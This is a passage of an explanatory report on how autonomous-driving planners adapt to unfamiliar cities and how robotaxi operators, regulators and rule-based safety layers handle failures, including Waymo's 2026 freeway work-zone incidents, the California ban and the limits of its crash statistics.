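| LLaDA | The traffic code | When correcting a plan |
| Regional descriptions | Map and recorded local traffic | Before driving, with retrieval on the road |
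| Physics-guided causal model | Nothing beyond its usual inputs | No adaptation |
| Very large and varied training data | Nothing if the city is similar, human demonstrations if it is not | No adaptation, or retraining before driving |

The requirements are cheaper to meet in some cities than in others. A company with a detailed map but no local fleet could start with NOMAD. If it already has people driving sensor-equipped cars there to make the map, it also has images and human paths, so avoiding demonstrations saves less. A company could also combine the approaches by training a policy on the map first, then on recordings of the junctions where its predictions of local drivers were worst.

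### Protection before adaptation is complete

NOMAD and RoCA change the planner before it drives in the new city, so engineers can test the result first. A human can drive while a company collects recordings. Test-time adaptation has no such preparation period, because it starts with the unadapted planner already in control.

With heavy image noise, SparseDrive recovered none of its lost accuracy during the first five frames of a scene, or about two and a half seconds. It recovered 25% over the next five frames and 46% by frames 31 to 35. The test restored the original network after each scene, so it did not show whether adaptation would keep helping over a longer drive. The check that accepts or rejects each change compares only positions, so a change can pass even if it makes a collision more likely.

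The car therefore needs a fallback from the start. A rule-based plan checker like Mosaic's would suit because it does not depend on the planner's changing parameters. It would still have the limits of constant-velocity forecasts, particularly at junctions.

Evidential mixing could, in principle, give the rules more weight when the car first arrives and gradually shift weight to the learned planner as engineers retrain it on local scenes and its evidence there grows. Engineers would still have to reset the weight of the rules after each retraining. If test-time adaptation changes the features from which the system estimates density, the evidence could rise or fall even though the scene is no more or less familiar.

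Deng and colleagues prepare their planner for places without a stored description by hiding the descriptions half the time during training. The planner then has to rely on general driving skill and what it can observe. This should help a car on its first day in a city, but it does not protect it if local drivers behave in ways the general policy does not account for.

A planner can also remain unreliable after adaptation. The unadapted Boston policy failed in 58% of the Singapore runs, and NOMAD's policy still failed in about 8%. The tests of NOMAD, RoCA and SparseDrive did not include a fallback, so they do not show how many of the remaining failures it would prevent. Some failures are predictable from the map, such as when NOMAD's policy drove erratically after starting in an unmapped car park. The car can detect from its position that it is outside the mapped road network, so engineers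 can specify a fallback for such places in advance.

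## How robotaxi fleets handle unfamiliar situations on real roads

When robotaxi companies enter a city, they supplement the cars' software by restricting where the cars may drive, opening the service in stages, and keeping people available to advise the cars remotely. They also design the cars to stop when they can't continue. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. But in 2026 they repeatedly drove into closed freeway work zones around Phoenix and San Francisco, where the company had years of experience.

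### Opening a new city

Waymo has people drive its cars through a new city to map it before the cars drive themselves. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes an expansion process that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

When California widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, the company planned to carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported on 8 July 2026 that Waymo would remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company was gradually admitting people who had signed up, which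 brought the service to 14 cities. Waymo opened San Diego to anyone with the app on 14 October, 98 days after Holt's report, according to its *From the road* (2026).

California requires some of these steps. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. For cars, each phase requires 50,000 miles. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicles are safe enough.

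California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires these miles to cover the whole operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as the area, road types, speeds and weather. The cars must be incapable of driving themselves outside those conditions. To change the operating terms of an existing permit, a company needs another 25,000 miles and an updated safety case.

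Tests of this length can rule out only frequent failures. If cars drive 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure, its true rate could still be as high as one in about 16,700 miles, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the mileage. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have 60 such failures a week, or 120 if the limit were based on only 25,000 failure-free miles. Waymo has driven far more than the minimum, with 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to a State Assembly analysis. But much of that mileage was on familiar streets, so it is weaker evidence about a newly added area.

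Restricting robotaxis to a set area keeps them off untested roads, but unusual events still happen within it. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (August 2026) reported that the cars kept encountering situations for which they had no scripted response.

### Remote help

The January 2026 draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, or tells it to stop safely, but does not drive. The car's own planner therefore still has to find a path through the scene that caused the trouble after an assistant gives advice.

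Remote advice is also slow compared with traffic. A car at 65 mph would travel nearly 300 metres during a ten-second exchange. If a car requests help only when its software detects a problem, mistakes the software makes with high confidence will go unnoticed. For example, the car would not request help if its planner predicted with high confidence, but wrongly, that it had priority at a Pittsburgh junction.

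Many cars can need help at the same moment. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stopping at intersections during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo said its cars had asked staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, and that the surge in requests delayed the answers. To see how quickly a queue can form, suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 100 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, 600 cars are still waiting at the end, and the last of them waits another 15 minutes.

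### The minimal risk condition

When a car cannot continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. California used to define this as a "low-risk operating condition". The January 2026 draft calls it a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The newer wording makes clear that the car has to stop, but doesn't guarantee that the stopping place is low-risk.

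The right kind of stop depends on the road and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately.

A draft United Nations regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the vehicle should stop completely and apply its parking brake. It may do so in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway or in the nearest parking space.

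UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved a regulation on driverless vehicles. The regulation was not yet in force in early December. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object. In the United States, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is revising guidance that remains voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs lists interactions with emergency responders among the possible topics for the revision, and comments are open until July 2027.

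### When stopping is dangerous

A robotaxi that stops in a live freeway lane depends on the drivers behind it reacting in time. A driver who is travelling at 65 mph, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 metres to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the robotaxi until it is 80 metres away, that driver cannot avoid a crash by braking alone.

Moving out of the lane can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible default after a collision, but the car had misclassified this one. California withdrew Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a human driver.

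Regulators may not learn when a robotaxi chooses a bad place to stop. In a proposal included in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering standards body SAE points out that the UN text requires a report when a vehicle fails to reach the safe state, but not when it reaches that state in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there.

A car can also obstruct traffic without any hardware fault. The UN draft forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), waiting at an unprotected turn does not break this rule. The ego vehicle at the Boston junction could therefore wait for a gap. It is harder to say how long it could stay there if it was waiting because it had misread the other drivers.

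Stopped cars cause the most trouble for emergency crews. California's 2026 rules let local officials close an area to driverless vehicles during an emergency, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. Companies must also answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to move a car manually. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates the emergency response provisions to 1 July 2026. First responders need manual control because a car that stopped when it couldn't find a safe path may also be unable to leave when directed.

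### Rule-based layers in production cars

Research on plan checkers suggests that rules can catch some of a learned planner's mistakes. Several companies describe similar arrangements in their products, including Waymo, with an onboard layer that checks candidate paths, and NVIDIA, with a learned driver and a conventional safety system running beside it.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published the formulas behind its rules. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, defines a safe following distance by assuming the worst. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates until it reacts and then brakes only moderately:

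distance = *vr* + *ar*²/2 + (*v* + *ar*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* the speed of the car in front, *r* the reaction time and *a* the greatest acceleration during that time. The car behind brakes at *b* or harder, and the car in front brakes at no more than *B*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with *r* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The safe distance is 25.7 metres. If engineers assume that the car in front can brake at only 6 m/s², the distance falls to 21.0 metres. The rule needs no learned forecast, but its guarantee holds only if the assumed limits are correct and the car has detected the other vehicle.

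Mobileye has documented its formula well enough for outsiders to check the mathematics, but they mostly have to take the companies' word for how much these layers improve safety on the road. To judge that themselves, they would need to know how often a layer rejects a plan, how often the rejected plan was safe, and what the car did instead. The tests of Mosaic's checker came close to providing this information, because they compared the same planners with and without the checker.

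California's review provides only part of this information. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a company has to describe how its evidence supports its safety case but does not have to submit all the evidence. The department also acknowledges that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so it asks each company to explain the standards and methods it used.

### Closed work zones and the freeway ban

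Waymo's cars had been driving on California highways for years, Paoletto reports, before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo prepared by driving millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, with artificial variations of traffic situations, and by agreeing on protocols with the California Highway Patrol.

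In April and May 2026, Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway work zones in 13 incidents around Phoenix and San Francisco (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). They drove past ramp-closure signs, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* A rider quoted by SFist (2026) described a car that accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks, drove through cones and left the police behind. In this account, which comes from a single frightened passenger, the car did the opposite of reaching a minimal risk condition.

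Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and filed a recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles, which were to stay off highways until they received new software. On 29 July it began restoring the rides, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

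On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The restriction covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused its freeway service elsewhere too. It had offered the service in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

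Waymo said the US 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions, and Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept after 13 earlier incidents, a recall and a software update. Three cars also made the same mistake at one closure, which suggests a shared cause in the software or the map, since separate sensor faults would be an unlikely coincidence.

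The ban works as a fallback for the whole fleet by keeping the cars off a type of road until the company can prove that they handle it safely. Unlike the fallbacks inside a car, it does not require the software to recognise that anything is wrong, but it came only after people had noticed the failures on the road.

### Finding the part that failed

The closures and the police manoeuvre would be difficult for many of the fallback designs tested in research. A closed lane can be empty, so a checker that looks only for collisions within two seconds may let the car enter it. A rule to stay in the drivable area doesn't help either if the map still shows the lane as open.

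Passing slow vehicles is normally reasonable, but not when they are patrol cars holding back the traffic behind them. A planner could predict the patrol cars' movements perfectly and still pass them if it did not recognize that they were controlling traffic.

None of the published accounts establishes which part of Waymo's system failed. At the US 101 closure, there are at least six possibilities:

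| Part of the system | What could have gone wrong | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Map and route | The map still showed the lanes as open | Map version and planned route |
| Perception | The car missed the cones or signs | Sensor data and detections |
| Predictor | It wrongly forecast that the work vehicles would stay clear | Forecasts at each moment |
| Planner | It gave the route priority over the closure | Candidate paths and their scores |
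| Safety layer | It had no check for closed lanes | Checks performed and their results |
| Remote assistance | An assistant gave bad advice, or the car never asked | Messages between the car and staff |

The January draft of California's rules defines an "imminent hazard" as a condition substantially likely to lead to a severe injury before an investigation can finish. The DMV can therefore act on a pattern of behaviour without knowing its cause, so the ban alone doesn't show what the cause was.

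The records that California requires might not show the cause either. The deployment rules define a data recorder that stores information about the sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. If there is no collision at a closure, there is no such period to record, and the definition leaves out forecasts. Waymo may well keep much fuller logs, and the DMV can request information about particular incidents.

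California has also changed what companies report from their tests. They used to report every disengagement, meaning every time autonomous mode was switched off. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary cases. Companies now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degraded performance that kept the system from driving reliably. The new reports should be easier to interpret, but they may miss some forecasting errors. If a test driver takes over because a local custom led to a wrong forecast, the company could decide that nothing malfunctioned.

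### What the 82% figure covers

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The article also gives Waymo's figure for serious crashes, a 95% reduction. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of that size over so many miles, but the result depends on how Waymo chose its human comparison.

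The figure describes the whole system on the roads where it operated, but is weak evidence about the newest cities. Holt reported in July that human supervisors had yet to be removed in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, so those cities could have contributed few driverless miles, if any, to data that ended in June.

An average can hide poor results in a city, even when that city is in the data. Suppose 20 million of the 270 million miles came from new cities, where the cars caused injuries as often as human drivers. The total would still show an 82% reduction if the reduction on the other 250 million miles was 89%. There is no evidence that Waymo's results split this way, but we can't rule it out from the total alone.

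Separate crash rates for each city would solve that problem, but they would not measure the predictor's accuracy. A forecast can be several metres wrong without causing a crash if the planner left enough room, the safety layer rejected the plan, or the other driver braked. A crash can also happen after a perfect forecast, as when another car rear-ends the robotaxi at a red light. The total in the California State Assembly analysis, 927 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA in 12 months, has the same limitation.

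Injury statistics also leave out the failures that matter most for fallback. A car that blocks a junction during a power cut, or drives through a work zone without hitting anyone, adds miles to the record but no injuries. The 82% reduction is therefore compatible with the freeway ban, because the cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous weakness in one uncommon situation.

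California's new reports on hard braking and immobilised vehicles could reveal more about new cities than injury reports do, because these events are likely to be more frequent. If the cars braked hard three times as often per mile in San Diego as on similar streets in San Francisco, poor forecasts would be one plausible reason. Engineers would need to compare the stored forecasts with what the other drivers did to confirm that.
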